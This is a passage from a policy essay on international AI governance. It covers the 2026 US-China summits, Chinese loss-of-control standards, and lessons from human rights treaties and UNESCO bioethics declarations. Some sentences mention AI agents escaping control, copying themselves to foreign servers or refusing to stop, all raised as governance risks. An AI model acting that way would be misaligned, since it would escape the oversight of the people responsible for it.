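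Neither president's position became part of the agreed outcome. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes one item on AI, in which the countries agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Nothing in the item concerns human control. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which might do more than the AI measures to prevent an accidental clash.

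The White House described the same dialogue and channel, but called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's list does not mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. On September 29, Trump ordered his own government to make the change, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A week later, CCTV News was still calling the planned talks a dialogue on *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), "artificial intelligence".

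Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person, whereas the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. If both governments signed a treaty promising to keep super intelligence under human control, one could apply the promise to every targeting program and the other only to machines more capable than people. After their next meeting, Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

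The incident channel has a similar gap. The White House did not define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. The American proposal before the summit was for alerts about incidents that threaten national security. According to *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (Guangming Online, 2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the dialogue as a way to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Misuse suggests criminals and terrorists. Neither description clearly includes an agent that escapes without anyone intending it, though that might be the most useful thing to report.

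CCTV News also said the channel was for *tufa shijian* (突发事件), "sudden incidents" or "emergencies". In Chinese emergency law this term covers threats to public order as well as accidents and disasters. A single phrase in a news programme can't show what the negotiators meant, but they would need to settle this kind of difference before anyone uses the channel in earnest. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, told the programme that he understood the channel was already operating.

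### The Shenzhen summit and military decisions

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view rather than an agreement between the two sides. Trump rejected global AI regulation the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

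The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agreement, saying in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes two narrower versions, one that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and another that nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

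These promises differ in scope. The broad version would cover a program that picks a supply route, while the narrow ones would leave out a single drone strike unless it counted as major. Bessent's agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, and Xinhua's account of the meeting contains nothing about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

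| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What both governments put in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | The same commitment, in separate statements |
| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI" dialogue, an incident channel and a shared new term | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel | The dialogue and the channel |
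| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI | Nothing on military decisions |

Bessent may have described a real conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on things that their officials write down later. Even so, a requirement that a person be "involved" would demand little, and both armies could probably keep every weapon they have. Under the American directive, a person is already involved in launching the radar-hunting drone, and China's paper would allow the drone as long as someone could suspend it.

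A case that CNN reported in September and CCTV News retold shows that human involvement can be a weak safeguard. An American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the military came to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board it when an officer reexamined the report and found that AI had helped to write it. Although people had been involved from the start, it took this second review to prevent a dangerous mistake, and a useful rule would have to require something similar.

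### Whether China means loss of control or political control

Some of this evidence suggests that Chinese and Western concerns about losing control of AI now overlap substantially. TC260 put the risk last on its list in 2024, then gave it a separate principle a year later. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models also treats loss of control as one of the main risks to assess, and California's SB 53 covers some cases in which a model evades its developer's control. Chinese and European engineers could probably agree on much of how to test for loss of control.

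The Chinese texts are also meant for use within China. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 is aimed mainly at Chinese officials, standards bodies and developers. Part of their evidence is that the government launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week. Within four months of the first framework's release, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect.

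The argument that controllability in China means political control rests on which rules China has made compulsory. Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025 that control of politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that this was unlikely to change. The labelling standards, which moved fastest, also help the government control information, although Western governments want labels too. A company can therefore be in serious trouble if its AI gives a forbidden answer, but circuit breakers are still only recommended. Sheehan and Singer also judge that China gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

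The two readings are compatible, because a ruling party that wants to control everything important has good reason to fear a machine that nobody can control. Sheehan and Singer describe this as a fear of AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". Beijing could sincerely want to stop AI agents from copying themselves to foreign servers, and Washington could easily cooperate on that even though it would not share Beijing's reasons.

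Governments could disagree about human control even when people can stop an AI system. Suppose a Chinese regulator used a circuit breaker to shut down an AI service that was helping workers organise a strike. A human would have stayed in control throughout, as TC260's texts require, but few Europeans would call it a success for human oversight. Governments could also disagree about restrictions on supply. TC260 lists export restrictions among the risks to AI safety, so China could argue that American chip controls make its AI less safe, while American officials defend them on security grounds.

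The concern about runaway AI looks genuine and widely shared, but governments still share very few obligations. The strongest sign of change would be a Chinese regulator punishing a company because its agent would not stop, even though nothing the agent wrote had broken the content rules.

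## What happened to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The AI principles are too recent to know what will become of them, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has a much longer record. Governments with opposed philosophies adopted it in 1948 as a non-binding list of general principles, then spent decades turning it into law. Researchers have had time to study whether the law changed what governments do.

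### How governments agreed on the text

The UN's Commission on Human Rights began its regular sessions in early 1947 under Eleanor Roosevelt. Equitas' *Happy 75th Birthday Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (2024) reports that a General Assembly committee discussed the Commission's draft at 85 meetings. The Assembly adopted the final text in Paris on December 10, 1948, with 48 countries in favour, none against and eight abstaining.

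The Declaration's drafters included P. C. Chang, a Chinese diplomat who drew on Confucian thought, and Charles Malik, a Lebanese Christian philosopher. Roth (2023), in *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*, calls them the Declaration's two philosophers. The delegates never agreed on where rights come from. In a draft of Article 1, nature gave people reason and conscience, and Brazil wanted to add that God had created people in his image. The final article mentions reason and conscience but neither nature nor God.

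The French philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the best-known description of this kind of agreement. In 1947 UNESCO surveyed thinkers about the basis of human rights. The survey's coordinator, quoted by UNESCO, said the answers came from "nearly all ideological approaches". In his introduction to the replies, which UNESCO published in 1949, Maritain described a UNESCO meeting where someone was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. Those people replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Sunstein later called this an incompletely theorised agreement.

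However, Maritain was talking about a discussion at UNESCO, and most of the diplomats who negotiated the Declaration did not take part in it. *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018) describes Maritain's formal part in the drafting as brief. In *Letters to the Contrary*, the anthropologist Mark Goodale recalls asking a political theorist for the evidence behind a "stunning claim" about UNESCO's committee of philosophers. The theorist named a recent book about Roosevelt, whose main source was the 1949 volume. The missing words in Article 1 are better evidence that the drafters set their reasons aside.

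The governments that abstained objected to the declaration's content as well as the reasons for it. Saudi Arabia opposed the right to change one's religion and equal rights in marriage. South Africa was introducing apartheid. The Soviet Union and five other communist states complained, among other things, that the text neglected national sovereignty.

Some of the wording also allowed different readings. Article 17 says that everyone has the right to own property "alone as well as in association with others", which could suit a country with private farms or one with collective farms.

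### From one declaration to two treaties

The Commission had planned to follow the Declaration with a binding treaty. Western governments tended to see rights as limits on the state that courts could enforce, while communist governments put more weight on the work, housing and health care a state should provide. In 1952 the General Assembly decided to write two treaties, called covenants. It adopted both in December 1966, but each needed 35 ratifications, and neither took effect until 1976.

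| | Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fair trials, free speech, freedom from torture | Work, health, education |
| What a state must do | "Respect and ensure" the rights | "Take steps" towards them, as far as its resources allow |
| Who supervised it at first | A committee of independent experts | The UN's Economic and Social Council, made up of governments |
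| When individuals could first complain to the UN | 1976, if their state accepted an optional protocol | 2013, if their state accepted an optional protocol |
| United States | Ratified in 1992 | Signed but did not ratify |
| China | Signed but did not ratify | Ratified in 2001 |

Governments split the text into two treaties because they disagreed about what a state owed people, how soon it had to deliver and who could check that it did. They could have kept disagreeing about why people have rights and still agreed on a single treaty.

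Two disagreements from 1948 also resurfaced in the drafting of the covenants. Neither covenant includes the right to property, because governments could not agree on when a state could take property and what compensation it should pay. The right to change one's religion became a freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion, largely to satisfy Muslim governments.

A state can also ratify a treaty but exclude some of its provisions by making a reservation. The United States reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed before turning 18, which the civil and political covenant forbids. It also declared that the covenant's main articles were not "self-executing", so Americans could not rely on them in court unless Congress passed a law to give them effect. Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on women's rights in 2000 on the condition that Islamic law would prevail wherever the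 two conflicted. Both countries appear as full members in a list of ratifications, much as the reviewers of AI guidelines gave one point to every document that mentioned fairness.

Governments also disagreed about who should judge these reservations. In 1994 the Human Rights Committee, the covenant's expert body, said it could decide whether a reservation was compatible with the covenant. The United States, Britain and France objected.

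The committee can hear complaints from individuals only if their government has agreed to it. Nielsen and Simmons noted in their 2015 article *Rewards for Ratification* that every OECD member had ratified the covenant on civil and political rights and the Convention against Torture. Six members had not accepted individual complaints under the covenant, and half had not accepted them under the torture convention. The United States had not accepted them under either treaty.

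Where a government has agreed to let the committee hear complaints, the committee can work out what a general phrase requires. Canadian law used to take aboriginal status away from women who married non-aboriginal men, but not from men who married non-aboriginal women. In a case that began in 1977, the committee found that this violated the covenant. Canada then amended the law, as *Human Rights Treaties Are an Important Part of the "International Health Instrumentariam"* recounts, although the committee could not force it to. The covenant doesn't mention aboriginal status, so Canada could not have known exactly what it was agreeing to when it joined.

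### Why simple comparisons mislead

A single case can't show whether treaties usually change what governments do. Ideally, researchers would assign treaties to countries at random, as a medical trial assigns a drug. But governments choose whether to ratify, and those that do differ from those that don't. This selection problem can make a treaty look more or less effective than it is.

Suppose researchers score countries from 0 to 10, with higher scores for less torture. If countries that ratified a treaty average 8 and the rest average 4, the treaty may have achieved nothing, because governments that hardly tortured anyone could join without changing much. Suppose instead that only brutal governments ratify, hoping to quiet their critics, and that the treaty raises their average from 2 to 3. The countries that ratified would still look worse than the others, even though the treaty had helped.

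Researchers can instead follow each country over time, but other changes may coincide with ratification. When a dictatorship falls, the new government might release political prisoners and ratify a treaty in the same year, and a researcher could credit the treaty for releases that the change of government caused. Researchers can adjust statistically for wealth, war and democracy, but a government's intentions are much harder to measure.

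### The early studies

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, studied genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly 40 years. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better human rights ratings than those that hadn't. But after Hathaway adjusted for factors such as economic development, war and democracy, ratification was "not infrequently" associated with worse ratings than expected. She found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices overall, though ratification was associated with better practices in full democracies.

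Hathaway acknowledged that abusive governments might be more inclined to ratify, or that outsiders might learn more about abuses in countries that had ratified. But she suggested that treaties could sometimes do harm. Ratifying a treaty expresses support for human rights, and if nobody checks a government's conduct, it may get credit for that support and face less pressure to change. She contrasted human rights treaties with an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency restrictions. Information about compliance with that rule is readily available, and earlier research had found that committing to it did influence governments.

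The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied in 2003 that the date of ratification was a poor measure of when a country accepted a norm, because acceptance is gradual. They also asked how ratification alone could make a government look legitimate to critics who were watching its conduct. Goodman and Jinks (2005) argued that scholars needed to specify the social mechanisms through which law influences states and the conditions under which each predominates.

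Nielsen and Simmons tested the idea that governments are rewarded for ratifying. They looked for more foreign aid, more trade and investment agreements, and more public praise after states joined the civil and political covenant, the torture convention or their complaint procedures. They found almost no evidence of such rewards. Some governments may have hoped for rewards that never came, but Nielsen and Simmons argue that governments would eventually have noticed. Their finding makes Hathaway's explanation less likely, though it doesn't explain away her statistical results.

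In *Justice Lost!* (2007), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui focused on the most repressive governments. They studied 182 states between 1976 and 2003, using ratings based on Amnesty International's reports that ran from 1, where torture was rare, to 5, where terror affected the whole population. They called a government repressive if it scored 3 or worse when it ratified a treaty. Repressive governments joined the civil and political covenant and the torture convention as readily as others did. The treaties mostly had no effect on the worst abusers, even many years later, as researchers who study decoupling would expect.

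There is now less reason to believe that human rights treaties make things worse, which is a different claim from saying that they fail to help. The Monkey Cage's *Do human rights treaties work* (2013) describes how the political scientist Yonatan Lupu took a method for estimating the political positions of members of Congress from their votes and used it to account for some states being more likely than others to join treaties. Lupu argued that this difference probably explains the link between ratification and abuse.

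### Courts and activists at home

Foreign governments have little reason to enforce a rights treaty, but the people it protects have a strong one. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2012) looks back on a 2009 book that started from this idea. Simmons expected a treaty to matter most where people had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success. People in stable democracies already have many of these rights, while people in stable autocracies have little chance of winning them through protest. The treaties should therefore have the most effect in countries whose political systems are changing.

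The statistics fitted this theory fairly well. *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018) reports that Simmons linked seven of the 13 agreements she studied to better practices, mainly in countries that were becoming democratic. But results could differ even for one treaty. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* reports that Simmons found weak evidence that ratifying the convention increased measles vaccination and no significant effect on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

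Simmons also studied campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia, because statistics alone couldn't show how people had used the treaties. Other research supports part of this account. Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink found that countries with specific treaty commitments had much more human rights litigation in their own courts, and Sikkink and Hunjoon Kim had earlier linked such litigation to better practices.

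*Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* explains that some scholars have turned to experiments because cause and effect are hard to establish from observational data. In one experiment, Simmons asked well-informed people in the United States and Colombia whether their government should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to collect intelligence. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that the torture convention outlawed such abuse and that their country had ratified it. The results suggest that people who know about a commitment hold their government to it. Random assignment avoids the selection problem, but the experiment measured opinions, not the treatment of detainees.

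Researchers disagree about where treaties work best. Hathaway found better results in full democracies, while Simmons found them mainly in countries in transition. *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?* found that improvement was typically more likely in countries that were more democratic or whose citizens took part more in international non-governmental organisations. Entman (2019), in *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed*, reports that the political scientist Emily Hencken Ritter argues that treaties work best against the most repressive governments, nearly the opposite of what Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded.

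Some of these differences may arise because the studies use different treaties, periods and measures. Chilton and Posner also warn that researchers who can choose among many treaties, groups of countries and statistical models are likely to find a positive result somewhere. There is reasonable evidence that courts and activists can use treaties to change what a government does, but much less agreement about which countries this happens in.

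### Stricter monitors and older trends

Many of these studies used ratings based on the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argues that monitors have come to expect more of governments over time. Suppose monitors mostly recorded killings in 1980, but by 2000 also recorded beatings in police cells. A government that stopped killing its opponents between those years but still beat them in custody might get the same rating in both.

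Fariss corrected for this by combining the ratings with records of events such as genocides and mass killings, which give a steadier baseline. On the corrected measure, countries that ratify human rights treaties show more respect for human rights. If the correction is right, earlier studies missed real improvements. Some critics dispute the statistical model behind the correction.

Chilton and Posner question whether the treaties caused the improvements, because human rights had been improving for decades before most countries ratified the main treaties. Countries almost never withdraw, so a country's years under a treaty come after its years without one. With human rights already improving, those later years would look better even if the treaty had no effect.

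To allow for these trends, Chilton and Posner applied five statistical models to seven pairings of a treaty with a measure of rights, some of them using Fariss's own scores. The treaties were the civil and political covenant, the torture convention and the women's convention. Only five of the 35 tests showed a statistically significant improvement. For each of those five, they then gave countries random ratification dates and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. In four of them, the result from the real dates was not clearly different from the results from random dates. The fifth, on women's political rights, was clearly different only by a lenient standard.

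They also noticed that Fariss's scores rise with ratification of treaties that have nothing to do with repression. A treaty on economic and social rights, for instance, shouldn't have much effect on torture, so the correlation may reflect a general trend.

Chilton and Posner's tests can't show that the treaties failed. They kept their models simple and did not check whether treaties worked only in particular kinds of countries, as Simmons's theory predicts. Their methods could also miss effects that took decades to appear. Hathaway had raised the possibility that treaties improve conduct everywhere, even in countries that don't ratify them, an effect that comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers would not detect. The average effect of these treaties is therefore still uncertain, but Fariss's work has made it harder to argue that they usually do harm.

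### Where the comparison with AI fails

The comparison works best for principles such as fairness and privacy, which mostly concern how governments and companies treat people in their own countries. Someone rejected by biased hiring software could use an international commitment in much the way Simmons describes, if a local court or regulator would hear the complaint. In China, where independent courts and public protest are weaker, her theory would predict that such commitments have less effect.

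The comparison with human rights works less well for the safety of powerful AI systems. Hathaway notes that a government's abuse of its own citizens doesn't directly threaten other states, so they have little incentive to police it. The civil and political covenant has an optional procedure for states to complain about each other, and no state used it in the covenant's first four decades. A government that stops torturing prisoners also doesn't fall behind a rival that continues.

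If the United States and China agreed not to train a certain kind of AI system, either could lose a military or commercial advantage if the other trained one secretly. They would have much stronger reasons than the parties to a rights treaty to check on each other and to retaliate against cheating. They would also have stronger reasons to cheat or to refuse to sign.

Domestic pressure might also be weaker. Torture victims know they were tortured and can tell a lawyer or a journalist, but a secret training run might harm nobody at first and might be known only to the company's employees and a few officials.

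## What happened to UNESCO's bioethics declarations

UNESCO adopted three declarations on bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, between 1997 and 2005. None has led to a global treaty, whereas the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 led to treaties that came into force 28 years later. In some ways the UNESCO declarations resemble the AI principles more closely than the 1948 declaration does, because they also set general principles for a fast-changing technology that governments and companies hoped to profit from.

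| Declaration | What it covers | One of its principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome and Human Rights, 1997 | Genetic research and its uses | Reproductive cloning of human beings "shall not be permitted" |
| Human Genetic Data, 2003 | Collecting, storing and using genetic data and samples | People should give informed consent before anyone collects their data |
| Bioethics and Human Rights, 2005 | Medicine and the life sciences in general | The effects of the life sciences on future generations should get "due regard" |

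### Why UNESCO chose declarations

The political scientist Adèle Langlois studied the negotiations and their results in *Negotiating Bioethics* (2013), with fieldwork in Kenya, South Africa, France and Britain. UNESCO chose a non-binding form each time for much the same reasons: governments can finish a declaration sooner than a treaty, more of them will accept it, and each can interpret it in its own way.

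UNESCO's members asked for a general declaration on bioethics in October 2003 and adopted one by acclamation just two years later. UN News Centre's *UNESCO adopts Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005) quotes UNESCO as saying that it was still up to states to create laws "appropriate to their cultures and tradition". That freedom made the declaration easy to accept, but it also made it hard for anyone to show that a state had broken it.

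### How the drafters reached agreement

Independent experts on UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee wrote the first draft of the 2005 declaration, and government representatives then revised it. Many of the changes made the text less demanding.

One argument was about whether to write "shall" or "should". An American diplomatic cable from May 2005, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, describes an informal meeting on the subject. Japan wanted "should" because the declaration was non-binding. Peru argued that since nobody would be bound, "we have the luxury" of using "shall". Canada answered that courts might give weight to a principle in mandatory language even in a non-binding document. Mexico proposed "should" except where states already had an obligation.

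The final text mostly uses "should", though it also contains phrases such as "are to be fully respected". Canada would have had no reason to argue over the verb unless it thought soft law could become binding without anyone signing a treaty.

An article in the experts' draft also stated, in substance, the precautionary principle that governments may act against a serious threat before scientists are certain about it. The final version replaced this with a general sentence about promoting "appropriate assessment and adequate management of risk". Suppose early evidence suggested that a virus used in gene therapy could spread from patients to their families. A government could have cited the draft as grounds for stopping the trials at once, but under the final text, governments that stopped the trials and governments that let them continue could both say they were managing the risk adequately.

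The negotiators dropped the definition of bioethics as well. Some people use the word mainly for medical ethics, while others include poverty, access to medicines or the treatment of animals. The declaration describes its scope instead, so governments didn't have to choose between these meanings. The negotiators also removed clauses that would have required periodic revision. The declaration still has its 2005 wording, although CRISPR gene editing arrived seven years later.

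### Critics and drafters

Richard Ashcroft, a British bioethicist, called the 2005 draft disappointingly vague. He pointed out that it never explained what "due regard" for future generations meant. He also thought that its stronger statements were looser versions of existing ethics guidelines. If he was right, the negotiators agreed most firmly on points that had already been agreed.

Members of the drafting committee saw the declaration as a necessary first step. The 1948 Declaration was a reasonable precedent, and the new text raised some subjects that older medical codes had largely left out. One was social responsibility, which included better access to health care and mattered a great deal to poorer countries.

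Ashcroft was right that the wording was vague. "Due regard" sets no threshold and doesn't specify who decides whether it has been given, so a ministry could comply by mentioning future generations in a report. But a vague first step can still lead to concrete measures, so the drafters' defence depends on whether any followed.

### Committees, courses and little evaluation

UNESCO concentrated on building institutions. It helped countries without a national bioethics committee set one up, trained members of new committees and produced a bioethics curriculum for universities. This work was probably most useful where there had been little before, because a hospital in a country with no ethics committee has nobody to ask whether a foreign company's drug trial is acceptable. A new committee can at least ask to see the consent form.

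Langlois compared the 2005 principles with guidelines and practice in Kenya and South Africa and concluded that countries had to adapt the principles to local conditions before they could apply them meaningfully. For example, a researcher may need permission from village elders before approaching anyone, and somebody has to decide how to keep that permission from replacing each person's own consent. A committee can cite the declaration as a reason to raise this question, but it has to work out most of the answer itself.

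UNESCO did much less to find out whether the committees and courses protected patients or research subjects. Their number is easy to report, but a committee that meets twice a year and approves everything counts the same as one that rejects dangerous trials. Better evidence would come from comparing the trials that committees approved, rejected or changed before and after UNESCO's help. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the result was real adoption rather than decoupling.

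### The cloning ban that everyone seemed to want

The principle against reproductive cloning had the best chance of becoming a treaty. The 1997 declaration had already rejected reproductive cloning, the UN General Assembly had endorsed that declaration, and hardly any government wanted to defend the practice.

Reproductive and therapeutic cloning begin the same way. Scientists replace the nucleus of a human egg with the nucleus of a body cell and get the egg to develop into an embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a womb so that a child could be born. In therapeutic cloning, researchers take the embryo apart after a few days to obtain stem cells, which they hope to use against disease.

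The General Assembly set up a committee in December 2001 to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning. Countries soon split over how much to ban. Costa Rica, with support from the United States and many others, wanted to ban all human cloning. Belgium, with Britain, China, Japan and others, wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each country decide about other kinds of human cloning.

The disagreement was about the moral status of the embryo. If an embryo is a human life, therapeutic cloning may be worse than reproductive cloning, because it creates a life in order to destroy it. A treaty that banned only reproductive cloning would then seem to approve the greater wrong. If an embryo is not a human life, a total ban would deny sick people possible treatments to protect something with a much weaker claim to protection. Both camps could accept a ban on reproductive cloning, but neither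 would accept the other's position on whether to ban therapeutic cloning too.

In November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings*. Belgium, Britain, China and Japan voted to postpone their own proposal, presumably because they feared the total ban would win. The Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but by November 2004 governments had given up on a treaty and agreed to work on a declaration.

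States disagreed even over a non-binding text. The declaration called on them to ban human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which makes the ban total, or "to the extent that", which lets each state decide which forms are incompatible.

Two governments that voted for the cloning declaration in the General Assembly's legal committee interpreted it differently. According to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), the American delegate described it as a call to prohibit all forms of human cloning, while the Russian delegate hoped that states would ban reproductive cloning but allow therapeutic cloning where it did not harm human dignity.

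Similar ambiguity had helped other declarations pass, because nobody knew who would lose from wording such as "due regard" for future generations. Here it turned governments against the text. Britain said it could not in good faith support wording that people might interpret as a total ban. China voted against the text because it was vague and might seem to forbid therapeutic cloning. South Korea objected that "human life" meant different things in different countries, cultures and religions. Britain already permitted therapeutic cloning research, and Japan had decided the previous July to allow it under strict conditions, so both could identify the scientists who would be harmed if the stricter reading prevailed.

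The committee approved the declaration by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. In March 2005 the full General Assembly adopted it by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. Several of its opponents, including Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, had already said it would not bind them or change their policies.

These votes don't reliably show what governments thought of cloning. Canada and Norway both banned all forms of cloning at home, yet both voted against the declaration. Norway saw no merit in a non-binding text, while Canada thought the vote had entrenched the differences and objected to bringing reproductive rights into the discussion. Belgium proposed quoting the 1997 declaration's sentence against reproductive cloning in the preamble, and even that passed by only 59 votes to 47. Supporters of a total ban may have worried that quoting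 a sentence about one kind of cloning would appear to excuse the other.

UNESCO's experts later reconsidered a treaty, but again none resulted. Meanwhile, dozens of countries passed their own bans on reproductive cloning. China, which had voted against the UN declaration, made it a crime in 2021 to implant a cloned or gene-edited human embryo. Lawmakers acted after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. The shared principle may have made such laws easier to pass, but in China the scandal better explains the timing.

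### A binding treaty in Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had less trouble making bioethics rules binding. It opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997, seven months before UNESCO adopted the genome declaration. States that join the Oviedo Convention must let people go to court to stop violations, compensate those who suffer undue harm and set suitable penalties for violations.

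States have been slow to ratify the Oviedo Convention. The Council of Europe's *Armenia becomes the 30th state to ratify the Oviedo Convention* (2025) reports the most recent ratification, in October 2025, when the organisation had 46 members. Britain and Germany have never signed. The usual explanation is that Britain found the convention too strict because it bans creating embryos for research, while Germany found it too permissive about research on people who cannot consent. Changing the convention to satisfy one of them would probably have made it less acceptable to the other.

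States that join the convention can still avoid particular duties. They may enter reservations where their existing law conflicts with a provision, and they can decide separately whether to join the additional protocols on cloning, transplants, research and genetic testing. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists these protocols alongside the convention.

The 1998 cloning protocol achieved what the UN could not, a ban on any attempt to create a human being who is genetically identical to another, living or dead. The drafters avoided the argument about embryos by leaving each state to define "human being". The Netherlands declared that it took the term to mean only people who had been born. But a country that regards an embryo as a human being can read the protocol as banning therapeutic cloning too.

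So an obligation can still mean something when it contains a vague word. A cloned baby would be a human being under every country's definition, and a doctor who deliberately produced one would break the rule in all of them. The states could enforce the part of the ban they agreed on while disagreeing about its outer limits. At the UN, supporters of the total ban insisted on settling those limits too.

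The convention's enforcement has gaps too. The European Court of Human Rights can give advisory opinions on it but cannot hear a complaint based on the convention alone. In 2021 the court turned down the first request for such an opinion, which concerned involuntary treatment of people with mental disorders. Almost thirty years after the convention was signed in Oviedo, stronger implementation is still among the Council of Europe's aims for 2026 to 2030, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts new Strategic Plan for Human Rights in Biomedicine*.

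### How a regulator made the Declaration of Helsinki binding, then dropped it

A government agency acting alone can also give a non-binding text legal force. The Declaration of Helsinki is a set of principles for medical research that the World Medical Association, a federation of doctors' organisations, adopted in 1964 and has revised many times. The association cannot fine anyone for breaking them, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale in the United States, used to require many trials conducted abroad to follow the declaration or local law, whichever protected participants better. The FDA could reject data from companies that ignored this requirement.

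The FDA's rule referred to the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki. In 2000 the World Medical Association revised the declaration to restrict trials that give some patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists. Suppose a company wants to test a new blood pressure drug in a country where few patients can afford the existing ones. Comparing the drug with a placebo is usually quicker and requires fewer participants, but some people with high blood pressure go untreated during the trial. The revision made such trials harder to justify, while the FDA often considered placebo comparisons the clearest evidence that a drug worked.

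In October 2008 the FDA replaced the declaration with good clinical practice, a detailed standard that regulators and drug companies had developed. It requires informed consent, review by an independent ethics committee, careful records, and monitoring. It omits the declaration's limits on placebos and its principles about care for participants after a trial. The FDA explained that the World Medical Association could change the declaration at any time without the agency's agreement and might add provisions that conflicted with American law.

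Critics objected that the FDA had lowered its ethical demands on companies that test drugs in poor countries. The agency's supporters could answer that inspectors can more easily check compliance with good clinical practice. Both points have force, since the new standard was more precise about procedure but did not address some of the hardest moral questions. A company running a trial abroad could now satisfy the FDA while violating the Declaration of Helsinki, though another country's regulator or an ethics committee might still require the company to follow the declaration.

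The FDA's worry about future revisions also helps explain why diplomats had cut the revision clauses from UNESCO's declaration three years earlier. A text that someone else can amend may become more demanding after a government has accepted it. Preventing amendments removes that risk, but in a fast-moving field the principles soon become outdated.

### Why some texts became binding

The cases differ in who had to agree. The UN sought a single position for nearly every state on a question that deeply divided them. The Council of Europe could go ahead without Britain and Germany, and the FDA needed no other government's consent. Both could therefore adopt rules with more force, though those rules applied less widely.

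Existing institutions also mattered. The FDA controlled entry to the American market, and companies changed how they ran trials to get in. States that ratified the Oviedo Convention already had courts that could apply it. This fits Mittelstadt's argument that medicine's principles work because of the institutions around them, though those institutions can also reject a principle when it becomes inconvenient. UNESCO's declarations had staff to support them, but no institution with comparable power to enforce them.

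How precisely the original principle was worded explains less. The 1997 sentence against reproductive cloning was far clearer than "due regard" for future generations, but it did not become a global treaty because negotiators tied it to a broader dispute. These are only a few cases. States may also have joined the Oviedo Convention because their laws already met most of its requirements, so its ratifications don't show how much difference it made.

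### How UNESCO's AI Recommendation compares

UNESCO's AI Recommendation repeats much of the pattern. UNESCO's members adopted a broad, non-binding text in November 2021, about two years after asking for one. Most of its duties are things governments "should" do, and its drafters declined to give a single definition of AI, saying it would need to change over time. The American Society of International Law quotes a passage asking states to "endeavour to employ effective AI systems for improving human health", which, like "due regard", would be very hard to violate.

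Other passages are firmer, such as one that rejects using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. A government could still deny that its cameras amount to *mass* surveillance, but critics have something definite to argue about. The Recommendation also covers practical policies such as ethical impact assessments, in which a government or company examines a system's likely effects on people before using it.

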